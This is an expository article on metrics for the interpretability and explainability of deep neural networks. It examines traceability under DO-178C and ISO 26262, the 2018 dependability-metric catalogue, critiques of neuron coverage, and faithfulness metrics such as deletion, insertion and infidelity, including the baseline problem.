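# Metrics for the interpretability and explainability of deep neural networks, and their limits for safety certification

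## What certifiers need and what an explanation of a network is

A deep neural network is a program that passes an input, such as a camera image, through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as the position of a pedestrian. Programmers write the arithmetic, but a training procedure sets the numbers in it, often millions of them, from examples. The network can be very accurate without its makers being able to say why it gave a particular answer.

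Researchers have developed many methods for explaining networks. Because explanations can be wrong or useless, they have also developed explanation metrics, which are formulas or procedures that score an explanation or the interpretability of a network. The opacity of networks is also a problem for safety engineers, who need certification before a network may control part of an aircraft or a car. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance, based on documented evidence, that the product meets its safety requirements. Certification standards assume that people wrote the software line by line to fulfil stated requirements.

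### Certifying a conventional program

The main document for aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that airborne software complies with its rules. The corresponding standard for cars is ISO 26262.

Developers start from system requirements, which describe what the whole system must do, and derive high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They then divide the software into components and refine the high-level requirements into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. Testers check the finished program against the high-level and low-level requirements.

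Borg (2019), in *Explainability First! Cousteauing the Depths of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a requirement that a car in autonomous highway mode keep at least 50 metres from the traffic ahead. If a radar reports the distance, engineers could refine this requirement into "read the distance every 20 milliseconds" and "if it falls below 50 metres, request braking", each of which takes a few lines of code.

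How much of this work a developer must document depends on the component's assurance level, which is the rigour a standard requires given how severe the component's failure would be. DO-178C has five levels, and level C has far more objectives than level D.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |
| D | Minor | 26 | High-level requirements that trace to the system requirements, and a program that satisfies them |
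| C | Major | 62 | Low-level requirements; tests that execute every statement in the code |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Tests that cover every decision in the code; more checks by someone other than the author |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Still more independent checks; extra verification of machine code that does not trace to source code |

ISO 26262 has a similar scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), but its letters are in the opposite order, with ASIL A the least strict and ASIL D the strictest.

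DO-178C mostly doesn't explain why meeting these objectives should make software safe. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the standard's reasoning as a chain of premises and conclusions. In many places they found no stated reason why the premises suffice and had to insert a stock statement that meeting the objectives is enough. They also placed the low-level requirements in a second argument, about how much confidence the evidence deserves, rather than in the main argument that the software does its job. On this reading, refining requirements down to the code gives people grounds for believing the rest of the evidence but does not prove that a program is safe.

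### The trace

A trace is a recorded link between two development artefacts, for instance a requirement and the code that fulfils it. The example in Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, could hardly be plainer. A requirement has the identifier REQ_123, and a programmer has written a function, f_1456, to fulfil it. The trace is a comment just above the function. In a C-like language it would look like this:

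```
// [REQ_123]
void f_1456() { ... }
```

An engineer looks up the code and the requirement and types the comment linking them by hand. The comment contains no argument that the function is correct, but somebody had to think about why the function is there, and an assessor can later follow the link in either direction. Starting from the code, the assessor may find a function that traces to no requirement, which is superfluous or, worse, does something nobody asked for. Starting from the requirements, the assessor may find one that no code fulfils, often because the developers forgot it. Traceability means that every requirement and every implementing artefact has such links, in both directions.

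Some low-level requirements legitimately have no parent among the high-level ones, because they follow from how engineers chose to divide up the software. DO-178C requires developers to pass these "derived" requirements to the system's safety assessors, since they can introduce unintended behaviour. The standard is also flexible about the order of work, so a team may write the code first and the traces last, provided that everything is consistent at the end.

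### Where the weights come from

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give a toy network with two inputs (x), four neurons (z) in two layers, and two outputs (y):

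z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  and  z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂)  and  z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃  and  y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the first layer gives 3 and 1, the second gives 6 and 0, and the outputs are 6 and −12. The larger output determines the result, so if the outputs stand for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the network has detected a pedestrian. Networks for real images work the same way on a much larger scale.

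Training sets the weights, such as the 3 in front of z₂. Engineers collect examples, such as street photographs, and people label each one with the correct answer. The engineers choose the arrangement of layers and a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. Software then repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. The engineers test the trained network on examples held back from training, change the layers or settings, and train again until the results stop improving. They then make the final assessment on a separate set of examples that they have not used before.

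Nobody in this process writes down that a weight shall be 3, or what the 3 is for. The requirement to find pedestrians guided the choice of photographs, and the photographs determined the weights, with no low-level requirement in between. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that such a requirement generally cannot exist, because engineers turn to networks when they have tried and failed to break the task into pieces precise enough to program.

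This is convincing for computer vision, but weaker for networks that replace an algorithm engineers already have. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes one such case, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact network in place of a slower conventional computation. Engineers can at least compare the network with the algorithm it replaces, although its individual weights are no easier to justify.

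The FAA reached much the same view of the weights in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which described a large network as thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic "that cannot be traced to higher level requirements". Ordinary code still carries out the multiplications, and an engineer can tag that code with a requirement, but the tag would justify only the multiplying, not the weight values that let the network tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

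In conventional software, test coverage can help reveal unintended behaviour, because a line that no requirement-based test executes may serve no requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Coverage therefore cannot be used to detect unintended behaviour in the network.

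On a slide about the 50-metre rule in a car that perceives traffic through a network, Borg asked, "Trace from Safe-Req-A1 to… what?" He listed the parameter values, the training examples, and something inside a human-interpretable model of the network as candidates, and left the choice as an open challenge.

The matter remains unsettled in certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report on work from 2021 to 2024, recommends new AI-specific standards. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues studied a hypothetical system in which networks read camera images to help keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. They assigned it to Level A for the exercise, and they too warn that existing standards may not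 be adequate.

### Two kinds of explanation

Borg's third candidate depends on someone being able to explain the network. From here on, an explanation means an account, for a person, of why a network gave an output or of what it has learned. An explanation of a single output might identify the parts of a photograph that led the network to report a pedestrian. An explanation of the whole model might describe what a group of neurons responds to, or which features matter most across all inputs.

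Most explanations of single outputs are attributions, which give each input feature a number for its importance to that output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang present a prominent method, integrated gradients. The user first picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and records along the way how strongly the output f reacts to a small change in each feature. The attribution of feature i is its average reaction multiplied by the distance the feature has moved:

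IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy network, the first output equals 4x₁ − 2x₂ everywhere on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 1), so its partial derivatives there are always 4 and −2. The first feature therefore receives 2 × 4 = 8 and the second receives 1 × (−2) = −2. The first feature raised the output, the second lowered it by a smaller amount, and the two values add up to the output of 6.

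An image has a feature for every pixel, so researchers usually show its attributions as a coloured picture, called a heatmap, which is easier to read than hundreds of numbers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce ten heatmaps for a handwritten 8 that a network had classified correctly, one for each digit the network could have chosen. Red pixels count in favour of an answer and blue pixels against it. In the heatmap for "3", a reader might expect blue on the left-hand strokes, because those strokes distinguish an 8 from a 3. The colours may seem plausible to a person without matching what the network computes. How well they match is called faithfulness, and many metrics are intended to measure it.

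Other methods work differently and can give different answers for the same image. LIME, for example, makes many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. Kwiatkowska and Zhang warn that such heuristic explanations are not robust to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. They contrast them with stricter methods, which look for a set of features that guarantees the decision however the other features vary within given limits. Such a guarantee is closer to what a certifier can use, though it still concerns one input. A requirement such as the 50-metre rule applies to every situation in which the car drives in that mode, so an explanation of the whole model matches it better, at least in form, than a heatmap of one image.

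Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that many authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, while others reserve "interpretability" for how the model works. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results (quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues). Below, interpretability means how well a person can understand what a network has learned, and explainability has EASA's broader sense, which covers both kinds of explanation.

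### A claim from 2018

Aravantinos and Diehl considered whether any of this research could help with traces. Their review of related work mentions a set of metrics for safety-critical networks, published by Cheng and colleagues earlier in 2018, that brought together various explanation techniques. They wrote of this research as a whole: "None of these are entirely satisfying nor do they relate directly to traceability." Even so, Aravantinos and Diehl thought the techniques might offer hints about what is worth tracing.

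They gave no metric-by-metric argument for this verdict, and they were proposing their own scheme, which does without explanations. SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019. In one of the reviews, which they printed as an appendix, the reviewer complains of how self-confidently they call all related work immature. None of this makes the verdict false, but it still needs to be tested.

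The statement makes two claims. "Entirely satisfying" is a judgement of quality that depends on how well the metrics measure what they are supposed to measure. The claim about traceability is more definite, and anyone can check it by looking at each metric's inputs. A score computed only from a network, some inputs and an explanation cannot show that nothing fulfils a requirement, or that a learned behaviour corresponds to no requirement. A single metric that takes a requirement as an input, and whose score changes when the link to that requirement is missing, would refute the traceability claim.

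## The 2018 catalogue of metrics for safety-critical networks

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018), a four-page conference paper, proposed eight metrics for neural networks in highly automated driving. Aravantinos and Diehl found these metrics unsatisfying. Both teams worked at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, and Cheng's team also included an engineer from the car-parts maker DENSO.

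The usual test criteria for safety-critical software carry over badly to networks. A tester who treated every neuron as a branch in a program would face a number of branches that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for scores that a computer can work out quickly, and they related each score to one or more of four attributes:

- Robustness means that the network withstands distorted images, including adversarial ones, which someone has altered slightly in order to fool it.
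- Interpretability means understanding important aspects of what the network has actually learned.
- Completeness means that the training data covers all important scenarios, so it describes the data more than the network.
- Correctness means that the network performs its perception task without errors.

| Metric | What it measures | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Share of all pairs of operating conditions that occur in the data | Completeness, correctness |
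| Neuron k-activation | Share of the possible on-off combinations of k neurons in a layer that the data produces | Completeness, correctness |
| Neuron activation pattern | Share of images of one scenario that activate an unusual number of neurons | Robustness, completeness, interpretability |
| Adversarial confidence loss | Average change in the network's confidence under the most damaging of several image alterations | Robustness, correctness |
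| Scenario-based performance degradation | Ordinary performance, broken down by scenario or marked down for missing scenarios | Completeness, correctness |
| Interpretation precision | Share of the image regions the network depends on that lie on the object | Interpretability, correctness |
| Occlusion sensitivity covering | Share of the object that the network cannot do without | Robustness, interpretability |
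| Weighted accuracy/confusion | Errors, weighted by how dangerous each kind is | Correctness |

### Two scores from one heatmap

The metrics interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity covering both start from an occlusion heatmap, a type of attribution that Zeiler and Fergus described in 2014. To make the heatmap, software covers part of the image with a small patch, runs the network again and records the probability it gives the original class. The software repeats this for every position of the patch. A low probability means that the network relied on what the patch covered. If the network draws boxes around objects, the software takes the highest probability of the correct class among the boxes that overlap substantially with the true one.

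The user then chooses a threshold, ρ. A position is "hot" if the probability there falls below ρ. The software also needs to know at which positions the patch hides part of the object, and it can work this out only if somebody has already outlined the object pixel by pixel. The two scores are:

interpretation precision = hot positions on the object ÷ all hot positions

occlusion sensitivity covering = hot positions on the object ÷ all positions on the object

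In the paper's illustration, a pedestrian takes up 30 pixels of the heatmap. Nine pixels are hot, and five of them lie on the pedestrian, at the head. Interpretation precision is therefore 5/9, or about 0.56, and occlusion sensitivity covering is 5/30, or about 0.17.

High precision is good because it suggests that the network bases its decision on the object itself. Covering should be low, since hiding a small part of a pedestrian shouldn't make the network miss the whole person. In a street photograph that Cheng and colleagues analysed, the network recognised a red car mostly from the car's own pixels, but for a person in front of it, many hot pixels lay outside the person. They advise engineers to test whether the network still finds such objects in other surroundings, and to add training images with different backgrounds. This is sensible advice for debugging. Interpretation precision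 was also an early example of the localisation scores researchers now use to check whether heatmaps highlight the right part of an image.

The paper fixes neither ρ nor the patch size, and both affect the scores. If ρ is higher than the probability for the intact image, nearly every position is hot, and the precision approaches the share of the picture that the pedestrian occupies. If ρ is very low, there may be no hot positions, which makes the precision 0/0. The precision is also undefined for a network that is robust to every small occlusion, even though such a network gets the best possible covering score. A larger patch hides more of the scene and touches the body from further away, so it tends to enlarge both sets of positions.

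Neither score has a pass mark, and it is hard to see how to set one. A network might find every pedestrian in a test while relying partly on the pavement around them, and a requirement to detect pedestrians does not determine how much reliance on the pavement is acceptable.

### Counting active neurons

The neuron activation pattern metric is the third that the paper links to interpretability, and it needs no heatmap. The user picks a layer of the network and a set of images that all show the same scenario, such as a straight, dry road in sunshine. Software counts how many neurons in the layer each image activates and groups the images by that number. The metric is the share of images that fall outside the largest group and the groups on either side of it.

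Suppose the layer has 100 neurons and the user chooses ten groups of equal width. Of 50 images, 30 activate between 40 and 50 neurons, 15 fall into the two neighbouring groups, and 5 activate more than 80. The score is 5/50, or 0.1. The reasoning is that similar scenes should produce similar activity, so an engineer ought to find out how the five outliers differ.

However, the count doesn't record which neurons are active, so two images could each activate 45 neurons, with none in common, and still land in the same group. This metric is the least justified of the three in being called an interpretability metric, because a low score is only weak evidence that the network treats the images alike and doesn't show what the neurons respond to.

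### Scenario coverage

Scenario coverage is the metric that comes closest to using a requirement, but the paper does not link it to interpretability. It starts from a list of operating conditions, which engineers could take from a requirement about where the car must work. The conditions in the paper's example are the weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), the road surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and the course of the road (straight or curvy).

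The software makes a table with a cell for every pair of values from different conditions. Weather and surface give 3 × 3 = 9 cells, weather and course give 3 × 2 = 6, and surface and course give another 6, for a total of 21. A photograph of a straight stone road in sunshine fills three cells, one for each pair of conditions. A photograph of a curvy tarmac road in rain fills three more, bringing coverage to 6/21, or 29%. A photograph of a curvy mud road under cloud fills another three and raises coverage to 9/21, or 43%. A second photograph of a straight stone road in sunshine would not raise coverage, because its three cells are already filled.

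Covering pairs of conditions is more manageable than covering complete scenarios, whose number grows exponentially with the number of conditions. For n conditions with at most α values each, there are at most α² × n(n − 1)/2 cells. But a dataset can score 100% and still contain no image of, say, a curvy mud road in rain.

An empty cell means that no data represents a combination of conditions in the requirement. Traces are supposed to expose such gaps, and Aravantinos and Diehl's own "domain coverage model" also relies on breaking down the operating conditions. But scenario coverage measures only the data. It would be the same for an excellent network, a terrible one and an untrained one, so it cannot link a requirement to anything the network has learned.

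Weighted accuracy/confusion also draws on safety considerations. Cheng and colleagues rate mistaking a pedestrian for background as the worst error, followed by mistaking a vehicle for background, and give false alarms the lowest penalty. They express the penalties only as one to four plus signs and leave the weights to the user.

The paper reports no test of whether networks with better scores fail less often. The metrics were still being evaluated in industrial projects, and the paper describes a "complete and validated" set as the ultimate goal. Aravantinos and Diehl cite the catalogue as a source of more elaborate scores for their own scheme, which requires developers to use a score to show that each new version of a network improves on the last.

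### The toolkit and its trials

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, who co-wrote the catalogue, built several of its metrics into open-source software. Their paper *nn-dependability-kit* (2018) also places these metrics in a safety argument, drawn as a diagram in which a claim branches into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. The top claim is that the network functions correctly, and the branches cover data preparation, training, testing and operation. Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity serve as evidence for the claim that people understand the network's decisions.

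According to the toolkit paper, this narrows the gap between safety goals and concrete evidence. It reasonably answers part of the 2018 remark, since an assessor can now trace a goal to a score. But the paper sets no threshold at which a score supports the claim, so the assessor could trace the goal to a score whatever its value.

The demonstration of scenario coverage used six photographs of a German motorway, each described by five conditions. The photographs covered 6 of the 72 possible combinations of all five conditions, but 32 of the 57 possible pairs of condition values. The software proposed a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night, seen from the inner lane, as the most useful next picture, which would add seven pairs. In another demonstration, random noise cut a network's confidence in its classification of a traffic sign from 100% to 16.6%.

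The toolkit also contains a tool that does take a requirement as an input, though it is not an explanation metric. In the example, a network looks at a list of up to ten boxes detected in the camera image and chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. It must never choose an empty slot in the list. Engineers write this rule as constraints on the inputs and outputs, and the software checks mathematically whether any input within given bounds could break it. The method suits this network because an empty slot is easy to define. A constraint stating which pixel values amount to a pedestrian is far harder to write.

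Cheng and colleagues say that a proprietary version of the toolkit helped to improve an Audi component for automated motorway driving, but they give no measurements. Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) give more detail in *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, which describes two trials. One network was used to detect signs of diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina, and the other to detect pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. Of the three interpretability metrics, they report only the activation pattern metric, which they used as a histogram. They skipped formal checking, the only tool that works from requirements, because they didn't understand the networks' features well enough to write down the properties to be checked.

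In the retinopathy trial, the team measured how many on-off combinations of neuron pairs the images produced in a late layer. For images of diseased eyes, this coverage rose to 64% early in training and ended at 34%. The team took the low coverage as a sign that the network had more neurons than it needed, though a tester might take it as a reason to run more tests. After the team pruned the network by 74%, predictions took less than half the time and overall accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 76.9%, but accuracy on diseased eyes fell from 63.0% to 59.1%. Weighted accuracy/confusion is meant to catch this sort of change, but the team does not report using it.

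The same trial tested a monitor that records which neurons are active for each training image and gives a warning when a new image produces an unfamiliar pattern. The network missed the disease in 341 of 3,483 images, and the monitor would have given a warning for 2 of them. Most of the others matched patterns from healthy eyes in the training data. The monitor is useful for detecting unfamiliar images, since the network was very confident about most of them, but a familiar pattern is not evidence that the network's answer is right.

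In the tunnel trial, the new system found all 97 stationary vehicles and all 186 pedestrians in a 32-minute test video, compared with 78 and 180 for the old system. Sahu and colleagues credit the toolkit with making the networks more accurate and robust. But the old system was conventional image-processing software, and neither trial included a comparable network developed without the toolkit, so the results don't show how much the metrics contributed to the improvement.

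### Neuron coverage and its critics

The neuron k-activation metric extends neuron coverage, an older score that researchers have tested far more thoroughly than the rest of the catalogue. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute.

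In the toy network from the previous section, a single test can bring neuron coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 0, the input (2, 1) activates three of the four neurons, which gives 75%, but the input (2, 0) produces the values 2, 2, 8 and 2 and so activates all four. The k-activation metric is more demanding. With k = 2, tests must produce all four on-off combinations of every pair of neurons in a layer, and (2, 0) produces only one of the four in each layer.

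Neuron coverage varies widely across experiments on real networks. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100%. The threshold probably accounts for some of the difference. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a small network whose coverage drops from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

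It matters more whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. In early studies, researchers found that coverage rose when they added adversarial images to a test set, and they took this as evidence of such a link. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, noticed that the added images had also made the test sets larger. They started with 5,000 ordinary images, which had a coverage of 58.5% on a finer-grained variant of the score. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

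They then compared test sets of equal size, using nine combinations of network and dataset and seven coverage metrics. Five of the metrics were versions of neuron coverage, and in most cases their correlation with the share of inputs that the network got wrong was weak, negative or statistically insignificant. When the test sets contained only ordinary images, none of the seven metrics had even a moderate correlation for any combination. This result counts less against the metrics because the networks made few errors on ordinary images and the test sets differed little from one another. One metric, which measures how far a network's activity departs from its activity on the training data, did better on sets that included adversarial images. It had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine combinations. But after a small change to one of its settings, most of the correlations that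 the team rechecked became negative.

Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately generated tests with high neuron coverage, producing 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which steer cars. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and the number of defects found, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but do not call it useless.

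Both studies relied heavily on adversarial images, and Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a defect whenever the network got such an image wrong. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the early testers also found faults because they were searching for adversarial images, and that high coverage had little to do with it. A certifier would care at least as much about errors on ordinary street scenes, but there is less evidence about those.

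Code coverage may not predict defects well either, as Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge, and this is a partial defence of neuron coverage. But code coverage also helps to reveal unintended behaviour, because an engineer can read a statement that no test has executed and find out what it is for, which is not possible with an inactive neuron.

Researchers have continued to refine coverage metrics. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, released a tool that computes six kinds of coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still justifies such metrics by analogy with code coverage. Yuan and colleagues published one of the most elaborate versions, NLC, in 2023. It drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, individually and together.

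Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that NLC's use of variance creates new problems. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so extra tests can reduce the coverage score. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim's team shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

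Kim's team also examined the assumption that a better test set should always have higher coverage. They planted artificial faults in 101 copies of a network. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of the faulty copies, while slightly altered images, which Yuan and colleagues had assumed to be the weaker test, exposed 46. The difference is small, but it contradicts the assumed ranking. Kim's team recommends judging coverage metrics by the real faults developers run into, and notes that no comprehensive collection of these exists yet.

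## Metrics that score explanations of single outputs

Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity covering are two of many metrics for scoring explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) searched the literature and found more than 400 that do so automatically. Quantus, a widely used toolkit, sorts its metrics into six families, and other researchers have adopted the scheme, for instance in the review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025). Five of the families are faithfulness, robustness, complexity, localisation and axiomatic checks. The sixth, randomisation, tests whether scrambling the network's weights changes an explanation, and is covered in a later section.

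A network small enough to check by hand makes the differences easier to see. Its four inputs measure how clearly an image shows a head (a), legs (b), a lamp post (c) and a pavement (d), and its output is a score for "pedestrian":

f = 3a + 2b + 0c + 1d

When all four inputs are 1, the score is 6. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, removing the head lowers the score by 3, the legs by 2, the lamp post by 0 and the pavement by 1. The correct attribution is therefore (3, 2, 0, 1). A wrong attribution, (1, 2, 3, 0), ranks the lamp post first and gives the pavement no importance.

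### Faithfulness

Most faithfulness metrics assume that removing an important feature should change the output. *RISE* (2018) introduced two of the most popular, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes features one at a time, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest, and records the output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better because it means the output dropped early.

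In the example, the mean of the recorded outputs can replace the area. With the correct attribution, deletion removes the head, the legs, the pavement and then the lamp post, and the outputs are 3, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.0. With the wrong attribution, it removes the lamp post first, and the outputs are 6, 4, 1 and 0, with a mean of 2.75, so deletion ranks the two attributions correctly.

Insertion instead starts with all features removed and adds them back in order of importance, so a large area is good. The correct attribution gives 3, 5, 6 and 6 (mean 5.0), and the wrong one gives 0, 2, 5 and 6 (mean 3.25). Both metrics also work for networks that draw boxes around objects. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaced the class probability with a measure of how similar the network's output remains to the original detection.

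*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that, on real images, deletion favours sharp heatmaps, which remove the decisive pixels at once, while insertion favours more spread-out ones, which also restore useful secondary detail. The paper recommends deletion, on the grounds that the images it alters stay closer to the original. The paper also introduces an explanation method that does best on deletion, but the argument about closeness is still a good one.

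Papers differ on whether a high or a low deletion score is good, which can cause confusion. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, a study of networks that read documents, used the area *over* the deletion curve, so a high score is good. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form on which the inventors of a metric would declare its assumptions, its known failures and how someone could game it. Their example form, for deletion, treats a high score as good, although it cites *RISE*, where a small area under the curve is good.

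Some metrics remove the pixels an explanation highlights and measure how far the network's confidence falls. The easiest way for an explanation to get a good score without being accurate is to highlight pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, like random noise. Confidence then falls because the image is unlike the network's training data, whether or not those pixels mattered. These metrics can also give an accurate explanation a poor score. If a network recognises a pedestrian from either the head or the legs, removing the head alone doesn't change its output, so an explanation that correctly highlights the head scores badly.

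Faithfulness correlation uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as a correlation across many sets S of features, all of the same size:

faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ φᵢ for i in S ,  f(x) − f(x with S removed) )

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. A perfect score is 1. With sets of one feature, the drops in the output are 3, 2, 0 and 1, so the correct attribution scores 1 and the wrong one scores −0.4. An image has too many possible sets to try them all, so software draws a random sample.

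A correlation does not depend on the scale of the numbers or on any constant added to all of them. The attribution (13, 12, 10, 11) therefore also scores a perfect 1, even though a reader would conclude from it that the lamp post matters almost as much as the head.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, penalises that kind of error. The user chooses a distribution of changes I to the input, and the software checks how well the attribution predicts their effect:

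infidelity = average of ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

Lower scores are better. If each change removes one feature at random, the correct attribution scores 0, the wrong one scores 3.5, and (13, 12, 10, 11) scores 100. But an empty explanation, (0, 0, 0, 0), also scores 3.5.

The infidelity score depends heavily on the choice of changes. If each change lowers a feature by only 0.01, the wrong and the empty attribution both score 0.00035, which looks excellent to a reader who does not know the scale. If the only change is to remove all four features at once, the wrong attribution scores a perfect 0, because its errors cancel out. Saifullah and colleagues used random noise as the change and got nearly identical infidelity scores for 11 of their 13 explanation methods, so they judged the metric unsuitable for their setting.

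Some explanations name a set R of important features without giving them numbers. Two further metrics apply to these:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the chosen features should be enough to support the output on their own, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them should lower the model's confidence in that output.

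Sufficiency and comprehensiveness always agree for the linear network, but they can disagree for other networks. Suppose the output is the larger of the head and leg inputs, plus half the pavement input. With all inputs at 1, the output is 1.5. The explanation "head" has a sufficiency of 0.5 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because the leg input keeps the maximum at 1 when the head input is removed. The explanation "pavement" has a sufficiency of 1.0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.5. Since lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, sufficiency favours "head" and comprehensiveness favours "pavement".

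Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict each other in this way. In their view, this happens because requiring an explanation to be faithful leaves open what it claims about the network, not because the measurements are faulty. They argue that whoever picks a metric decides what the explanation claims, and should justify that choice based on the setting.

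They tried this on the notices in which US lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit. The legal setting justified some of the choices in a bank's proposed procedure and left others open. An applicant seeking to certify a car or an aircraft would need a comparable argument, and would probably find it harder to make because no law defines what the explanation is for.

### The baseline problem

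A network needs a number in every input, so software can remove a pixel only by replacing it with something else, such as black, the average colour, a blurred version of the surroundings or random noise. This replacement is called the baseline, and integrated gradients needs one too. Bhatt and colleagues list several proposals for choosing it, including an input for which the output is close to zero, the mean of the training data, and a replacement that a generative model has learned.

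The choice can change the result even for the linear network. Suppose that "removing" the head means setting a to 1, the value it already has, while the other features still go to 0. Deletion now gives 6, 4, 3 and 3 for the correct attribution, with a mean of 4.0, and 6, 4, 4 and 3 for the wrong one, with a mean of 4.25, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.75 to 0.25. An attribution of (0, 2, 0, 1), which gives the head no importance, scores better than both, with a mean of 3.25. A similar problem arises with a black baseline when a pedestrian wears a black coat, because replacing black pixels with black ones changes nothing.

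In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used deletion to score more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier. They used over 2,000 images and repeated the scoring with different baselines. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline, so a researcher could choose a baseline that favours a particular method.

They also proved that the problem exists for linear models. If the baseline is zero, integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and a method that multiplies each gradient by its input get the best possible deletion score. If the software adds random noise to a feature instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, score best.

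To see why, suppose that the head in the pedestrian network is barely visible, so that a = 0.1, while the other inputs are still 1. Setting a to 0 changes the output by only 0.3, and setting b to 0 changes it by 2, so the legs should come first. But adding random noise of up to 1 to each input can change the output by up to 3 through the head and up to 2 through the legs, so by this test the head should come first. Both rankings are correct about the network. The first describes how much each feature contributes to this output, and the second describes how strongly the output would react if the feature changed. An assessor who doesn't know a deletion score's baseline therefore can't tell which of the two it measures.

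When Picard and colleagues compared 11 baselines on 14,000 explanations, insertion looked much more stable than deletion. They found that this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images so heavily altered that they no longer resembled the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion therefore mostly measures how quickly an explanation makes the image resemble the training data again.

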